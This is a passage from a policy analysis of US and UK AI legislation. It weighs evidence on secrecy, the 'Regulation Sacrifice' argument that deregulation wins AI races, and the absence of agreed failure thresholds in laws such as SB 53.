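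Defence bills also attract votes from both parties. The House passed the 2026 act by 312 to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20. But most members were voting on pay, ships and weapons, and a few may not have known that the act included the committee on advanced AI. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill refers to adversaries and has support from senators of both parties, but it has not advanced. The register of hostile states split the Commons. A measure seems to benefit from being in a bill that has to pass, rather than from the security argument itself.

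### Secrecy, racing and deregulation

A good deal of evidence supports the complaint about secrecy. The Trump administration did not publish its letter to Anthropic or the framework it wrote afterwards, so members of Congress could not judge the danger for themselves. In Britain, ministers added the AI clause so late that, in Smith's view, peers and MPs would have only one real chance to examine it. Regulations will set out the details later. Incident reports under the cyber bill go to regulators, the NCSC and affected customers, not to the public.

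California requires companies to publish their safety plans, but the public has no right to see individual incident reports. The state will release only an anonymised summary each year. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a report may explain how to break into a system.

The argument about racing comes mainly from *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, which uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country becomes safer by removing rules that slow its AI companies. The essay disputes three promises behind this belief. The first is a lasting lead over rivals, which the essay argues is unlikely because AI spreads quickly. The gap between the best American and Chinese models on one measure fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The second is faster innovation, but the essay argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. The third is greater national security.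 The essay argues that deregulation gives adversaries better propaganda tools in the short term, then makes bioweapons easier to build, and eventually leads to AI systems that nobody can control.

Later evidence supports the first point. According to the House chairmen's report of November 2026, Zhipu's model was about five months behind an American one at cyberattacks. A five-month lead is too small to justify giving up safety rules permanently, although someone who expects AI to start improving itself could reply that five months might then be decisive.

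The record on deregulation is mixed. Trump's executive order of December 2025 closely fits the essay's account. He described the United States as being in a race with adversaries and told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws. But Congress had twice declined to block such laws itself. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and that winter supporters of a similar measure failed to get it into the defence act. Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week after the executive order. If security talk made regulation indefensible, as the essay suggests, the Senate vote should have been much closer.

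In Britain, Reynolds feared that British users would lose American products, which is mainly an argument about dependence. He mentioned the competition between the United States and China but did not argue that regulation would help China win.

In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, safety means keeping the rate of dangerous failures below a level that society has accepted, and proving this before use. Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies have replaced this standard with vaguer ideas such as alignment with human values, and that talk of an arms race then helps governments put AI into military systems that would not have met the older standard. On this view, a law can mention loss of control and still do very little for safety, and the no-hostile-actor test would not detect the problem.

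None of the measures in the table sets an acceptable rate of failure. SB 53, which does better than most on the test, requires the largest developers to disclose the thresholds they use to identify dangerous models, but it lets each company choose its own. A developer could set a high threshold, publish it and comply with the law. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the Energy Department might have set common standards, since the bill would have required it to propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress. In Britain, the Commons committee put the lack of agreed thresholds first in its list of gaps, and the AI clause leaves thresholds to regulations that ministers have yet to write.
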